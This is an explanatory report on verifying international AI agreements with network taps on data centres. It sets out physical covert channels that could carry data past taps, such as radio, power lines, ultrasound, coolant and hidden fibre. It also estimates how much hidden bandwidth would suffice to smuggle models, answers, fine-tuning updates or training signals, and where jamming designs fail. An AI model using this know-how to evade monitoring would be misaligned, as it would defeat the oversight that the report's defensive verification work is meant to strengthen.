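# Physical side channels from AI servers: how data could bypass network taps, and the defences

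## What is a network tap on an AI cluster, and what could get past it?

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable while letting it continue to its destination. Stock exchanges use taps to keep time-stamped records for financial regulators, and telecommunications companies use them for lawful interception. AI governance researchers have proposed that an outside party tap the cables of an AI data centre, so that it could check, weeks or years later, what the owner had used the machines for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that states might agree to test every powerful model for the help it gives to someone seeking weapons of mass destruction, and to hold back any model whose risks look unmanageable. Such an agreement would need this kind of checking because no state would want to rely on another's word.

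The operator owns and runs the monitored servers (papers on the subject usually call it the "prover"), and the verifier checks the operator's claims. The verifier can get a full account from a tap only if data has no other way in or out. But servers give off radio waves, draw power from a shared supply, make noise and warm the water that cools them. A dishonest operator might use any of these to carry data around the tap.

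### From accelerator to building

The basic unit of an AI data centre is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic that neural networks need. Most accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Several accelerators share a server, servers are stacked in racks, and a group of racks that works as one unit is called a pod. Pod sizes vary widely. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) uses a pod of 32 servers and 256 accelerators, and estimates that a building with 200,000 accelerators would hold just under 800 such pods. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (MIRI, 2026) uses a newer NVIDIA pod of eight racks with 72 accelerators each. Google's pods can exceed 9,000 accelerators.

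Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wrote both of these pieces and much of the other design work on taps for AI clusters. Nearly all of this work is desk research, so its figures are estimates rather than measurements.

Engineers sort the traffic by direction. North-south traffic passes between the data centre and the outside world, and includes users' questions, the model's answers, diagnostics and administrators' logins. East-west traffic stays inside the data centre. It includes the intermediate results that accelerators exchange when a calculation is too large for one chip, and the models and data that servers load from storage.

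Traffic between accelerators is far heavier than north-south traffic. Cankaya estimated the north-south load of the 256-accelerator pod from figures that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published for its own servers. If 26 of the 32 servers each produce 14,800 tokens a second (a token is a word or a piece of one), the pod produces about 385,000 tokens a second. Each token is usually sent in its own wrapper and takes up about 250 bytes, so the total is 0.77 gigabits per second, which a cheap network card can handle. According to Baker and colleagues, the links between individual accelerators run at around a terabyte per second, so one link can carry about 10,000 times the north-south traffic of the whole pod.

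### Why tap cables instead of trusting the chips

An accelerator's built-in security features could in principle record each program it ran and sign the record with a secret key. Baker and colleagues grant that this would give the most direct view of the computation of any method, but the verifier would have to trust the chip. In an agreement between the United States and China, one side might have to rely on processors designed or made by companies under the other's jurisdiction. Such security features also have a mixed record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own products and AMD's, and a flaw in the silicon usually lasts for the life of the chip. Replacing four million accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

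Inspecting the chips does not establish that they can be trusted either. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites sabotaged chips that researchers made by altering only the doping of the silicon. The change adds no circuitry and is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. The paper also notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

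With a network tap, the verifier does not have to trust the accelerator. A separate, much simpler device records the data going in and out, and engineers can fit it to existing data centres. This makes verification less precise, because the verifier has to infer from outside what the chips were doing, and encrypted traffic reveals little unless the operator shares the keys under controlled conditions. Baker and colleagues think such methods suit agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computing. They count taps as one of six layers of verification, alongside the chips' own security features, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

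Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, proposed a related scheme, "digital perimeters" that would fingerprint the traffic of a whole cluster. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* explores the simpler measure of capping the bandwidth between small groups of chips, so that they can answer users' questions but cannot train a large model together. Like a tap, a cap fails if data can travel between the chips by another path.

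### One request through a tap

When a user asks a chatbot a question, the question reaches the data centre in encrypted form. A gateway decrypts it, and the text travels down a cable to the pod that will answer it. The tap sits on that cable and computes hashes of the data passing in both directions. A hash is a short string of fixed length that works as a fingerprint. Anyone with the same data can compute the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash. The tap hashes groups of packets, the small units into which networks divide all traffic, without separating the user's question and its answer from the file transfers, administrators' logins and other people's sessions on the same cable.

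Only the hash goes to the verifier. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending it over a dedicated fibre with a passive splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics that sends a copy of the light to the operator. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so it can confirm that the verifier's device is sending nothing else. Both sides record when each hash arrives. The operator stores the underlying data for as long as the agreement requires.

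Once the verifier holds the hash, the operator cannot change the stored data without causing a mismatch. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and challenges the operator to produce the data behind them. Under the plan in Cankaya's overview, the data stays on site even then. The operator feeds it into a sealed group of computers inside the data centre, some trusted by the operator and some by the verifier. These computers check the data against the hash, run the declared model again on the same question, and compare the new answer with the recorded one. They then test whether the agreement permits that model and that use. They output little more than a pass or a fail. The operator fails the challenge if the data is missing or does not match its hash. If the second run cannot reproduce the recorded answer, an investigation follows, since the cause might be a technical fault.

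The verifier needs surprisingly few checks. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will hit at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching an operator that has falsified one record in a thousand, however much traffic the data centre handles. But if only one record in a million were false, the same number of checks would have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. Sampling also cannot detect data that never passed the tap, because such data leaves no hash to sample.

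### Where taps would go, and what they would cost

The edge of the data centre is the cheapest place for a tap, since all north-south traffic passes through a few fibres there. Cankaya priced the parts for a site with 200,000 accelerators, allowing for 100 times the traffic that serving users would generate. The tap would need about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. That is roughly 0.01% of the cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which an outside estimate puts at $9.3 billion. The total covers only materials, and he leaves open what real traffic at the edge consists of. Similar equipment is already in use at Deutsche Börse, which records the traffic of its Frankfurt exchange with 60 off-the-shelf devices.

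Speed matters less at the edge than between accelerators, so the tap can receive each packet and retransmit it, which also lets it strip out hidden signals. A device that does this is called an active warden. An edge tap cannot stop a secret computation inside the building. As Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge, the tap only makes it hard for the operator to get the results out.

Taps on east-west links would expose more of the computation. Cankaya estimates that taps on the storage network would cost 0.3 to 0.5% as much as the data centre, and taps on the optical links between accelerators 0.2 to 1.5%. The links between accelerators carry so much traffic that a tap could record only random samples. Links within a rack are often copper, which a glass splitter can't tap, so a tap there would need the cooperation of the companies that make the switches or signal boosters. As manufacturers pack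 more accelerators into each copper-wired rack, more of the traffic can't be tapped with a splitter, and a verifier has to depend more on taps outside the rack.

No international agreement announced by early December 2026 provides for any of this. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. Amodo is building the nearest thing to a deployment, a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of NVIDIA H200 accelerators. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Amodo rates both the physical security of the equipment and the means of assuring that taps are correctly in place as "not on track".

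### Side channels and covert channels

All of these designs assume that data can enter or leave only through the tapped cables, but side channels and covert channels could bypass them. *Side Channels*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), defines a side channel as an accidental leak through a medium not designed for communication. A covert channel is a deliberate leak through such a medium.

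A side channel and a covert channel can rely on the same physics. Anderson learned to program in 1972 at a schools' computer centre in Glasgow, on an IBM 1401 with a 1.5 MHz clock. A radio tuned to that frequency gave a loud whistle that varied with the data in the machine. The whistle was a side channel, and some people used it to debug their programs. A schoolfriend then wrote routines of different lengths and called them in sequence so that the computer played a tune, which made the leak a covert channel. Writers on AI verification often use "side channel" for both, as in the title of MIRI's survey.

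### Who is hiding what from whom

The best-known threat of this kind is an outsider stealing secrets from the equipment's owner, who therefore has a strong incentive to stop the leak. In 1960, when Britain was negotiating to join the European Economic Community, its security service noticed that the enciphered traffic from the French embassy carried a faint trace of the original text, and built equipment to recover it. NATO governments later spent billions of dollars a year on shielding against such attacks, though Anderson writes that after the Cold War people started to realise that usually nobody had been listening. An AI company faces the same threat from anyone who wants its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

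The verifier's equipment is also a risk to the operator, because a tap handles some of the operator's most valuable data. Baker and colleagues warn that without strong precautions a tap could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They suggest that all parties use the same simple, published designs, and that the operator scan the devices, take apart a random sample and restrict what the devices can transmit. Cankaya notes that the audit computers work directly on model weights and customer data, so even a few bits leaked to the verifier could matter.

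Another threat is an operator that hides its own workloads from the verifier. It might run or train a forbidden model, and it would need some way to send in instructions and bring out results. The rest of this report is mainly about this case, which is unusual because the sender owns the building and the hardware. A spy outside an embassy can use only the signals that happen to leak, whereas the operator can choose the servers, write the software, and hide a transmitter inside a power supply or lay fibre in the floor before the verifier arrives. It can also put a receiver just outside the perimeter, the physical boundary across which only monitored links may carry data, and rehearse on a replica of the whole installation. Cankaya and colleagues compare the position to an insider threat. Standard shielding is a poor guide to it, because the owner of a shielded room normally wants the shield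 to work. The operator's one weakness is that it is a covert adversary, meaning that it will cheat only if it expects to get away with it.

### The routes past a tap

MIRI's survey covers the physical media that could carry a signal out of a rack, pod or building. The table lists the survey's main routes, plus the tapped cable itself and heat, which the survey sets aside as too slow to need a defence.

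| Route | How it could carry data past the tap |
|---|---|
| Radio and magnetic fields | Chips and wiring give them off as they work, and a hidden antenna could add more |
| Power cables | The sender varies the power that the servers draw, or puts a signal directly on the wire |
| Hidden optical fibre | A very thin strand fits inside almost any solid object |
| Sound in air | Small transducers exchange ultrasound between racks or through vents |
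| Vibration in solids | Racks, floors and pipes conduct ultrasound |
| Coolant | The water in the pipes carries both sound and electrical signals |
| Heat | Temperature rises and falls with the computing load |
| People and objects | Somebody carries a storage device in or out, or plants a bug |
| The tapped cable itself | The timing of packets, extra wavelengths of light or unused fields in a message carry a second message |

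Cankaya claims in the survey that there are finitely many independent physical channels and that a defender can cover them all. He calls this a strong claim and asks readers to attack it, which seems right for work from a three-week research sprint. Of these channels, ultrasound and hidden fibre need extra hardware that an inspector might find. Radio emission and power-line signals can come from ordinary servers running unusual software, and if time were short, MIRI would have the verifier deal with those two first.

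## How much hidden bandwidth would defeat the monitoring?

A tap can be useful even if some data leaks around it. Its usefulness depends on the hidden bandwidth, which is the number of bits per second that can cross a monitored boundary without anyone recording or detecting them. MIRI proposes to tolerate a few kilobits per second in and out of each rack or pod, and uses 5 kb/s in its worked example. A dial-up modem of the late 1990s was about ten times faster than 5 kb/s. Whether the cap is low enough depends on what data the operator wants to move.

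### Why a cap and not zero

The main reason to cap the rate of a hidden channel rather than eliminate it is cost. The rate depends on the range of frequencies the channel can use and on how far its signal stands above the noise, so more shielding or jamming keeps lowering the rate but never brings it to zero. A defender who wanted to reach zero would also have to block heat and low-frequency magnetic fields, which carry data too slowly to matter under a cap in the kilobits. MIRI expects a cap to make the defences far cheaper, though nobody has yet built a prototype to test that.

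The cap also makes sense against an adversary that wants to stay hidden. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography: cheating is not worthwhile when *P* × *C* is greater than *G*, where *P* is the probability of detection, *C* is the loss from exposure and *G* is the gain from cheating. Sensors and inspections raise *P*, while a cap on leakage lowers *G*, since a secret workload is worth little if its results can't get out.

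Security researchers have proposed a similar limit to prevent the theft of model weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than that, whatever the method. The limit works well for weights because they are large. Text is much smaller, which causes most of the problems with the kilobit cap.

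MIRI's figure describes what is physically possible, and real transmitters would fall short of it. But the figure is not based on any experiment with covert workloads. Cankaya says it is an open question what an operator could do with a given amount of hidden bandwidth.

### Moving a model and moving its answers

MIRI's example is a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each, or 560 gigabits. At 5 kb/s, the transfer would take about 3.5 years. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model leaked over months or years may have lost its value by the time the transfer is complete. The paper is about theft, but the same delay would hurt an operator trying to smuggle in an undeclared model or bring out one it had trained in secret.

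Bulk use of a model also needs far more than 5 kb/s. Cankaya considers a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that produces 10^8 tokens a second. Sending out 0.1% of that output means moving 100,000 tokens a second, which takes 1.6 to 3.2 Mb/s at 16 to 32 bits per token. Sending out 0.01% takes 160 to 320 kb/s. He calls these thresholds somewhat arbitrary.

An operator that wants only selected answers needs much less bandwidth. By this report's arithmetic, a 5 kb/s channel carries about 312 tokens a second at 16 bits per token. That is 27 million tokens a day, or 27,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. The same channel could send a 256-bit encryption key in about a twentieth of a second, and a choice between two options takes a single bit.

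Sixteen bits per token is also more than a sender needs. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues compressed chatbot text by running the same small language model at both ends. The model predicts each next token, and the sender spends few bits on tokens to which the model gave a high probability. Versions of the model tuned to particular topics losslessly compressed the text to about 9% of its original size, or roughly 1.5 bits per token. At that rate, 5 kb/s carries more than 3,000 tokens a second. Both ends must compute exactly the same predictions, because a small numerical mismatch can corrupt all the text decoded after it, but an operator that controls both ends could ensure that they match.

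A secret workload can therefore be valuable even if little of its output leaves. At Cankaya's rate of 1,000 tokens per GPU per second, MIRI's pod of 576 GPUs produces 576,000 tokens a second. Much of this could be reasoning, drafts and failed attempts that nobody outside needs to see. If no more than one token in 1,800 had to leave, 5 kb/s would be enough for the whole pod, even without compression. So the cap would stop an operator from running a secret chatbot service for the public, but not from using a pod to work on a weapons design or a military plan and collecting the conclusions.

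Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also tested how few bits can be useful. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempted problems in maths, science and coding, then generated ten yes/no questions about its own solution for a larger model, Claude Opus, to answer. Opus can work out the questions independently, so only the ten answers have to be sent. Of the problems that Haiku had failed but Opus could solve, Haiku then got 23 to 72% right on the easier benchmarks and 7 to 38% on the harder ones. These figures overstate what ten bits can carry, because Haiku did nearly as well on most of the easier benchmarks when it answered its own questions, and because Opus had access to the correct solution when it answered.

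MIRI calls a channel of a few kilobits per second "borderline useless" for covert distributed inference, in which several pods run one model together. A model of about 70 billion parameters may pass 8,192 numbers across the split for every token. At 8 bits each, these would take 13 seconds to send at 5 kb/s. But the operator has little reason to split a model this way, because MIRI notes that a single modern rack has enough memory for more than two copies of even the largest models.

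### Adding up the leaks from many pods

Even with a cap on each pod, the total leak from a data centre can be large. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs would contain about 347 pods of 576 GPUs each. If each pod leaked 5 kb/s, the total would be 1.7 Mb/s, enough to leak the 70-billion-parameter model in under four days.

| What crosses | One pod at 5 kb/s | 347 pods at 5 kb/s each |
|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit encryption key | 0.05 seconds | Under a millisecond |
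| An answer of 1,000 tokens, at 16 bits per token | 3.2 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| A model of 70 billion parameters, at 8 bits each | 3.5 years | 3.7 days |
| A model of a trillion parameters, at 8 bits each | 51 years | 53 days |

Compression also affects whether the leak exceeds Cankaya's threshold of 0.1%. His cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 174 such pods, which together could leak 870 kb/s. That is about 0.05% of the cluster's output at 16 bits per token, but nearly 0.6% if the text is compressed to 1.5 bits per token.

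These totals assume that every pod transmits at the full cap, that the signals do not interfere with one another, that nobody notices any of them, and that the data gets out of the building. A second barrier at the outer wall could reduce the total further, unless the operator collected the signals on a computer elsewhere in the building and had someone carry the data out.

Using more senders usually raises the operator's risk of discovery, especially if each needs hidden hardware. The formula for random checks of records also applies to hardware inspections, provided an inspection never misses a hidden device. Suppose inspectors open ten of the 347 pods. If only one pod has a hidden transmitter, they have about a 3% chance of finding it, but the operator needs 3.5 years to move the model. With transmitters in 35 pods, the transfer takes 37 days and the chance of discovery rises to about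 65%. If every pod has a transmitter, the first inspection finds one.

Software that makes ordinary chips transmit leaves no device to find, so the defender has to rely on sensors. If the risk of detection depends on the total time pods spend transmitting, spreading the transmission across more pods doesn't change the risk. One pod sending for 3.5 years and 347 pods sending for under four days both add up to about 1,300 pod-days. With a 0.1% chance of detection per pod-day, the operator would face a 73% chance of detection either way. This calculation assumes that the chance of detection on each pod-day is independent of the others. It would not be if the operator had rehearsed on a replica and found a signal that the sensors miss in every pod.

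Spreading the leak across many servers does help the operator finish sooner. In an example from Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 10,000 compromised servers each leak a ten-thousandth of a model and finish before anyone can step in. An alarm that comes after the whole model has leaked is too late for a company guarding its weights. It is more useful under an agreement between states, because it still exposes the cheating, and the prospect of exposure deters a covert adversary.

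### Covert training across pods

Training is usually spread over many machines with data parallelism, in which each group of accelerators holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After every step, the groups average their updates to the model. For a model of 70 billion parameters at 16 bits per value, each group must share more than a terabit per step. Sending that at 5 kb/s would take seven years, so MIRI is right that such a channel is useless for data-parallel training.

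But researchers who want to train models over ordinary internet connections have found ways to communicate much less. In a method called DiLoCo, each group trains alone for *H* steps, then shares only the total change, which cuts the traffic by a factor of *H*. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a team at Google let the groups run at their own pace, so a slow or broken one didn't hold up the rest, and got models about as good as those from conventional training. An operator with an unreliable hidden channel would benefit from that tolerance, but the groups still have to exchange every part of the model in turn.

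Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model of 72 billion parameters over the internet with volunteers who each supplied at least eight GPUs. It performed about as well as older models of similar size trained on conventional clusters. The volunteers' machines synchronised every 30 training steps. They divided the changes to the model's parameters into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This made the messages more than 146 times smaller. Each machine kept a record of the changes it had left out and added them to later rounds.

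Even so, each participant would have to send about 16 gigabits per synchronisation, which would take 36 days at 5 kb/s. The run lasted more than 110,000 steps, or about 3,700 synchronisations, so the sending alone would take over 360 years. A perfect code would cut each position from 12 bits to about 7.4, and each synchronisation to 24 days. For comparison, *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that an exchange for an 8-billion-parameter model took 12 seconds on average, over a connection that never exceeded 500 megabits per second, which is 100,000 times the cap.

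An operator could synchronise the copies less often, but *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that they drift further apart the longer they train alone, which makes their average a worse guide to how the model should change. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) still describes the synchronisation step as high-volume. These methods would need to improve by a factor of thousands before the cap allowed anyone to pre-train a large model across pods.

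A different family of methods avoids sending the changes at all. In evolution strategies, each worker adds a small random disturbance to the model, tests the result, and reports its score as a single number. The other workers know the starting value, or seed, of the random number generator that produced the disturbance, so they can recreate it exactly and move the model towards the disturbances that scored well. The workers only have to send the scores, however large the model is.

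*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows et al., 2025) made evolution strategies practical for models with billions of parameters. Its method was competitive with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, at improving language models on reasoning tasks. At 16 bits per score, a 5 kb/s channel carries 312 scores a second. Earlier work tested at most 1,440 disturbances per update, and the channel could carry the scores for an update of that size in under five seconds.

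Others have used the same trick to fine-tune models after their main training. *SeedFlood* (2026) sends only a seed and one number for each update. *Federated Full-Parameter Tuning of Billion-Sized Language Models* (2023) reports communicating under 18 kilobytes, which would take about half a minute at the cap.

Pre-training is harder to do this way. Sarkar and colleagues found that it needs a very large number of disturbances, and they used up to about a million per update. Sending the scores for one such update would take nearly an hour at 5 kb/s, and the workers also have to test the model with every disturbance. They did pre-train a language model, but it was a recurrent network they had designed for the purpose. So the cap is a strong barrier to pre-training across pods, but a weak one to fine-tuning a model the pods already hold.

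The cap does not stop training that fits inside one pod, because none of the heavy traffic crosses the perimeter. Cankaya thinks a planned NVIDIA system with 576 GPU chips in a single rack could pre-train what counted as a frontier model in April 2026. The cap would limit only what the operator could bring into the pod before such a run and take out afterwards.

### What has to come in and what has to go out

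An operator running a secret job has to get instructions in and results out, and also keep the job itself from leaving a trace at any taps inside the building. If the job needs a model the verifier does not know about, the operator has to smuggle that in too.

An operator can easily send hidden instructions in over the tapped cable, because users can type anything into a chatbot and the instructions can be disguised as ordinary questions. Outgoing traffic has much less room for hidden messages, because it has to match what the declared models would have produced from the recorded inputs. Cankaya guesses that a tightly controlled tapped link would still let out around 100 bits per second. If so, a physical channel at 5 kb/s could carry 50 times as much, and the cap matters mainly for outgoing data.

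Some workloads need a lot of inbound data. An undeclared model of 70 billion parameters would take 3.5 years to bring in, and if the verifier periodically wiped the servers' memory, the operator would have to start again each time. The 1.1 trillion tokens of text used to train Covenant-72B would take about ten years, even at 1.5 bits per token. An operator could send such files through the tapped cable instead, but the tap would hash them and the operator might later have to account for them. Cankaya regards the forbidden use of an approved model as the hardest violation to catch, because the model is already inside and only questions and answers have to move.

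Very little extra data can also turn an approved model into a different one. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained only a few numbers, which determine a change to a model's original weights. Anyone who has those weights and the same fixed random matrices can rebuild the change from the few numbers. Training 13 of them, or 26 bytes, raised the score of a Qwen model with about 7.6 billion parameters from 76% to 91% on a set of school maths problems. A 5 kb/s channel could carry 26 bytes in about 0.04 seconds.

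That result is probably close to the best case. Qwen's earlier training may have included similar problems, and the method worked this well only with reinforcement learning. Training on worked examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. But even a more conventional add-on for an 8-billion-parameter model, with 3 million trained values at 16 bits each, would take less than three hours to send. An operator that trained such an add-on in secret would not need to move the full model in either direction.

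### The auditing room

The sealed computers that check the operator's records need a much stricter limit on leakage. Some of these machines belong to the verifier and handle the operator's secrets, so here it is the operator who fears a leak. Cankaya writes that there is "practically no tolerance for leakage to the verifier".

The verifier's machines are programmable, so a malicious program could search all the data it can access and send out only the most valuable fact. One bit could reveal whether a company had trained on a particular dataset, or whether a certain customer used its model. The operator could not take back a leaked secret, whereas a verifier that misses one leak from the main servers may still catch the next.

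Even the official result can carry a hidden message. The machines release a verdict only if they agree, so a malicious machine could send the verifier one bit per audit by choosing whether to force a disagreement. Sending a 256-bit key would take 256 audits, about half of which would fail. Cankaya therefore suggests that the two sides agree in advance how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

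The auditing room might hold as few as three racks, so the parties could guard it in ways that would be impractical for a whole data centre. But if secret data is never to leave the building, each monitored site would need its own room, and every extra room is another place where data could leak. Cankaya leaves open whether a few shared rooms would be safer, because the operator would then have to send its data to them securely.

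## What limits the rate of a hidden physical channel?

A cap of 5 kb/s per pod is of little use unless the verifier can show that the defences keep every hidden channel below it. Nobody can test every transmitter an operator might build, but information theory gives a maximum rate that applies to all of them.

### Decibels

Engineers compare powers in decibels (dB) because the ratios are often enormous. The International Telecommunication Union's standard *Use of the decibel and the neper in telecommunications* (2015) defines the ratio of two powers in decibels as 10 log₁₀(*P*₁/*P*₂). So 10 dB means ten times the power, 20 dB a hundred times and 3 dB about twice. At −30 dB, the first power is a thousandth of the second. Decibels add when ratios multiply, so a signal that loses 40 dB in a wall and another 20 dB in the air beyond has lost 60 dB, which leaves a millionth of its power.

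Engineers measure absolute power in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt. A signal of −100 dBm has a power of one ten-billionth of a milliwatt. Attenuation is the loss of power between two points, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the ratio of signal power to noise power at one point.

### The Shannon–Hartley formula

The maximum rate is

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + SNR)

*C* is the capacity in bits per second, the highest rate at which data can arrive with as few errors as the receiver wants. *B* is the bandwidth in hertz, the width of the frequency range the signal occupies. The "hidden bandwidth" of the last section is a rate in bits, so it corresponds to *C*. The SNR is a plain ratio, not a value in decibels.

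The bandwidth determines how many separate pulses the sender can transmit each second. The SNR determines how many pulse strengths the receiver can tell apart, and the logarithm turns that number into bits. For example, a telephone line with 4 kHz of bandwidth and an SNR of 20 dB has a capacity of 4,000 × log₂(101), or about 26.6 kb/s.

No real device quite reaches this rate, because the sender would have to encode its data in ever longer blocks, with ever longer delays. Well-designed radio links come close, so a defender can't count on purpose-built hardware falling far below it. A server that uses its memory chips as a crude transmitter would fall much further short.

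The formula also assumes that the noise is random. A receiver can subtract a steady hum, however loud, once it knows the pattern. For a given power, random noise spread evenly across the band lowers the rate most, so a jammer's output has to be unpredictable to the operator.

### The defender's version

MIRI turns the formula into a limit that a defender can influence. Let *S* be the strongest signal the operator can send without being caught, *a* the fraction of its power that gets past the barriers, and *J* the power of the noise that the defender adds. The SNR is then at most *Sa*/*J*, and

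*C* ≤ *B* log₂(1 + *Sa*/*J*)

Any other noise at the receiver only lowers the rate further. Each kind of defence acts on a different part of the formula.

| Term | Meaning | Defences that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| *B* | The range of frequencies open to the sender | Filters that block whole ranges |
| *S* | The strongest signal that escapes detection | Inspections for hidden transmitters, and sensors that force the sender to be quieter |
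| *a* | The fraction of the signal that gets through | Metal enclosures, filters, physical gaps |
| *J* | The noise that the defender adds | Jammers |

The defender has an advantage because it can put sensors inside the enclosure, where the signal is still at full strength, while the operator's receiver picks up only what passes through the wall.

To hold the capacity to 1% of the bandwidth, the defender must keep log₂(1 + SNR) at or below 0.01. The SNR can then be at most 2^0.01 − 1, or about 0.007 (−22 dB), so the noise must be at least about 144 times as strong as the signal. Holding a channel with 1 GHz of bandwidth to 1 kb/s limits the capacity to a millionth of the bandwidth. The SNR can then be at most 2^0.000001 − 1, or about −62 dB, so the noise must be at least about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal.

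MIRI mentions that some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 dB between 100 MHz and 10 GHz. We can't compare this attenuation with the −62 dB figure, which is a signal-to-noise ratio, without knowing how strong the signal and the noise are.

A one-milliwatt sender behind such an enclosure produces a signal of −100 dBm outside. If the defender adds no noise, the only noise at the receiver is thermal noise, the faint random signal that all warm matter produces. According to TU Berlin's *Band-Limited Channels and the Sampling Theorem*, this amounts to −174 dBm for each hertz of bandwidth at room temperature, or −84 dBm across 1 GHz. The SNR is then −16 dB and the capacity is about 36 Mb/s, some 7,000 times MIRI's cap. Practical receivers add 3 to 8 dB of noise, which would still leave several megabits per second. Shielding alone would have to weaken the signal by about 139 dB to reduce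 the capacity to 5 kb/s.

Added noise can make up the difference with very little power. In this example, 0.03 microwatts reaching the receiver, spread over the 1 GHz, would be enough. But MIRI's example design puts the jammers inside the enclosure, and MIRI counts it as a benefit that the metal shields the outside world from them. The wall then weakens the signal and the noise equally before they reach a receiver outside, so it barely changes the ratio between them.

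The error can be very large. With a one-watt jammer inside the enclosure, MIRI's formula gives a capacity of one bit every two hours, but if the wall also weakens the jamming by 100 dB, the capacity is about 1.4 Mb/s. The formula does work for a receiver in another pod, because that pod has its own jammer with no wall between it and the receiver. For a receiver in the corridor, the defender would need a thicker wall, a second jammer outside the wall, or sensors good enough to limit the sender to about 3.6 microwatts.

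### Why a wider band helps the sender little

A sender might try to escape the limit by spreading its signal over more frequencies. But a receiver that listens to a wider band also lets in more noise. When the SNR is well below 1, the two effects nearly cancel, and the capacity approaches

*C* ≈ *P* / (*N*₀ ln 2) ≈ 1.44 *P*/*N*₀

where *P* is the signal power at the receiver and *N*₀ is the noise density, or noise power per hertz. The bandwidth has dropped out. The table shows this for the −100 dBm signal against thermal noise.

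| Bandwidth | SNR | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 MHz | 10 dB | 8.6 Mb/s |
| 25 MHz | 0 dB | 25 Mb/s |
| 250 MHz | −10 dB | 34 Mb/s |
| 2.5 GHz | −20 dB | 36 Mb/s |

This also makes the −62 dB target less extreme than it looks. If the sender concentrated the same signal power in 1 kHz, the signal would be more than half as strong as the noise in that band. To keep the rate under 5 kb/s, the signal power at the receiver has to stay below about 3,500 times the noise power in a single hertz, whatever the bandwidth.

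A wide band still requires more power from the defender, who has to supply that noise density at every frequency the sender might use. One watt spread over 10 GHz gives a tenth of the density of one watt spread over 1 GHz. If the noise is uneven, the sender can put its power where the noise is weakest, so a jammer with a high average noise density may achieve very little if it leaves a gap at one frequency. The general form of the formula accounts for uneven noise by adding up the capacity of many narrow slices of the spectrum, each with its own SNR.

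Another exception is a sender that has to avoid detection. The argument so far holds the sender's power fixed, but a covert sender can safely use more power in total if it spreads that power thinly across a wider band. *Undetectable Radios* (Zhang, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) showed that the amount of data it can send undetected grows with the square root of the product of bandwidth and time, so a band 100 times wider would let it send ten times as much. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proved the underlying square-root law, under which transmitting for 100 times as long also yields only ten times the data, so the average rate falls to a tenth.

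*S* and *J* are not fully independent either, because noise can hide a signal from the defender's own sensors. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026) found in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* that the amount of data that can be sent undetected grows in proportion to the noise the listener fails to subtract.

### Why low frequencies are slow

A signal that uses only frequencies below 200 Hz has at most 200 Hz of bandwidth. It could still carry any amount of data if there were no noise, because the receiver could distinguish arbitrarily small differences in signal strength. Noise limits the rate, and each additional bit per second per hertz requires roughly twice the signal power. To carry 5 kb/s in 200 Hz, or 25 bits per second per hertz, the sender would need a signal-to-noise ratio of about 75 dB, which means signal power more than 30 million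 times the noise power.

Such an SNR is hard to get at low frequencies. ITU's *Radio noise* (2021) lists lightning, electrical machinery and power lines among the sources of background noise, and a data centre is full of electrical machinery. Low-frequency links can be slow even with a huge transmitter. The US Navy communicates with submarines at 3 to 30 kHz because these frequencies penetrate seawater, and its shore stations broadcast at 50 baud (50 symbols per second), according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Very Low Frequency (VLF)*.

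MIRI relies on this argument when it leaves magnetic fields out of its defences. Slowly changing magnetic fields pass through metal that stops radio waves, but the metal blocks more of the field as the frequency rises. In measurements that MIRI cites, the field behind 1 cm of copper hardly varied with frequency below 200 Hz and had vanished by 100 kHz.

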